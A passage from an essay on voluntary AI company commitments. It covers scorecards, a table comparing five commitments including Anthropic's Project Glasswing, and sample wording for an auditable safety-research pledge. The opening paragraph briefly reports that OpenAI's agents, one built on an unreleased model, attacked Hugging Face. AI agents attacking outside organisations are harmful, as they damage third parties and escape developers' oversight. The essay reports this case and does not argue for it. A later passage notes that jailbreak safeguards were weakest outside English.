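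OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The Institute had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so the grade was a poor warning of the attack. The reviewers' comments were more useful, since one of the models behind the attack was unreleased. The reviewers had complained that companies do too little to examine the risks of using models internally, and that outside tests of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of broad internal use.

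### The case for scoring disclosure

Scores like these are defensible because a company that has kept a promise can usually raise its score just by publishing the evidence. Some security details should stay secret, but each of the White House indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

A commitment also can't have any effect until the company delivers on it. If a company can't show that it issued its credits, there is no need to spend a year studying their effect on cybercrime. A cheap check of whether 16 companies delivered can show which promises are worth a more expensive study.

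Some evidence suggests that scorecards themselves have an effect. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on an index that has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from companies and campaign groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear information they could use. This suggests that campaigners used the scores for more than publicity, though it doesn't show that users' rights improved.

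Tests of behaviour can make up for part of what the scorecards miss. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is based on how models act under attack, so a company can't improve its result by publishing a better policy. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it publishes the underlying results and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. That policy matters because Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers.

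### Five commitments compared

The table applies the six questions to five real commitments. "Unknown" means that no published evidence was found, though the company may have unpublished evidence.

| Question | gpt-oss-safeguard | Model Risk Bench | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's certificates | New Delhi language pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | An open guard model that applies the user's own policy | Shared tools to find and reduce model risks | Early access and up to $100 million in credits, to give defenders an advantage | Certify 10 million Americans by 2030 | Strengthen testing in underrepresented languages, with no number or date |
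| Delivered? | Yes, October 2025 | Yes, December 2026 | Access yes, amount of credits used unknown | Not due yet, number so far unknown | Unknown |
| Used for the purpose? | A few named testers, regular use unknown | Its list of risks is in a public index, other use unknown | Yes, partners found over 10,000 serious flaws | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intended outcome? | Unknown | Unknown | Hundreds of fixes, effect on attacks unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
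| Additional? | Unknown, other guard models existed | Unknown | Unknown, partners report much faster bug-finding | Unknown | Unknown, companies already wanted Indian customers |
| Harm or gain? | Harm unknown, may attract developers to OpenAI's models | Makes training to the test easy, supports Nvidia's chip business | Extra work for maintainers, customers for Anthropic | Harm unknown, some learners may become customers | Harm unknown, better products for a large market |

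Project Glasswing has by far the most evidence, partly because Anthropic publishes enough for others to criticise. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 that month. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents 217 as the whole project's total. That is too low, because the ledger leaves out partners' own products, including Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes.

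The quality of the findings is also disputed. By May, outside security firms had confirmed 90.6% of the findings they had reviewed, according to techAU's *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles* (2026). By November, the rate was 94.2%. VulnCheck questions how this rate accounts for about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

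Partners reported finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla found ten times as many flaws as it had with an earlier Claude model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. These comparisons are better evidence of additional effect than a total alone. But Mozilla had used the earlier model on an older version of Firefox, and partners may also have assigned more people to the search after joining a prominent project.

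None of this shows whether defenders have gained a lasting advantage. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

A better test would measure how long organisations take to install a fix and how soon attackers exploit the flaw, before and after the project began. It should report results for small organisations separately. In *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told IT Brew that it was still unclear how much the project would help people with fewer resources, since critical infrastructure is very hard to patch.

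Model Risk Bench is only days old, so it is too early to criticize it for what is still unknown. Nvidia said it would help developers with everything from finding weaknesses to "measuring the effects of mitigations", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Outsiders could check this by testing models before and after developers use the kit. The fairest test would use the five benchmarks, out of 17 in Gray Swan's tracker, that Nvidia did not help to develop.

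The New Delhi pledge is harder to assess because it sets no target. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. It reports tests in which safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. AI judges also differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

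This is useful work on the right subject, but it doesn't establish that any signatory acted because of the pledge. It also suggests that when a company uses an AI judge to score its model in Telugu, its future reports under the pledge should include how often human speakers agree with that judge.

### How to word a promise that people can check

Wang and colleagues single out the seventh White House commitment as especially vague. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and pursuing several other aims. One published paper could satisfy the part about research. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its promise could write something like this, with its own figures in place of these invented ones:

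> During 2027 we will pay $5 million in cash for outside research on preventing jailbreaks. A panel with no one from our company will choose the projects, and researchers may publish without our approval. The goal is for at least three developers to adopt a new safeguard from this research by the end of 2028, and for each safeguard to halve the success rate of attacks in an independent test. Before the first payment, we will publish what we spent on such research in 2026, and count only spending above that amount. By 31 March 2028 and again a year later, we will report every payment, the results, which developers adopted them, and any misuse or sales we know to have followed. An outside auditor will check both reports. If we pay less than $5 million in 2027, we will give the difference to a public research fund within 90 days.

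The company can fairly promise the payments because it controls them. It doesn't control what researchers discover or whether a rival adopts the result, so the clause treats adoption as a goal to report on. If the money produces nothing useful, readers can see that the company kept its promise but missed its goal.

Spending in 2026 is an imperfect baseline because the company may have planned an increase anyway, but it is much easier to audit than a later claim about what the company would have done without the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether it changed their plans.

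The clause should also specify what counts as evidence, because companies can assess themselves generously. Meta claimed that publishing details of its models kept its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the action it took, which makes checking easier, though Anthropic still decides which actions to list.

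Precise promises may attract fewer signatories. A company's lawyers can quickly approve a phrase like "advancing AI safety research", but the company has to budget for a promise that specifies a sum, a deadline and an auditor. Governments could keep the public text short and put the details in an appendix, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

A commitment could also give companies different duties. The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse did this for Meta and Microsoft, which run different kinds of platform. In a commitment on safety research, a large developer might pay $5 million, while a small one might give outside researchers access to its model with the filters off.
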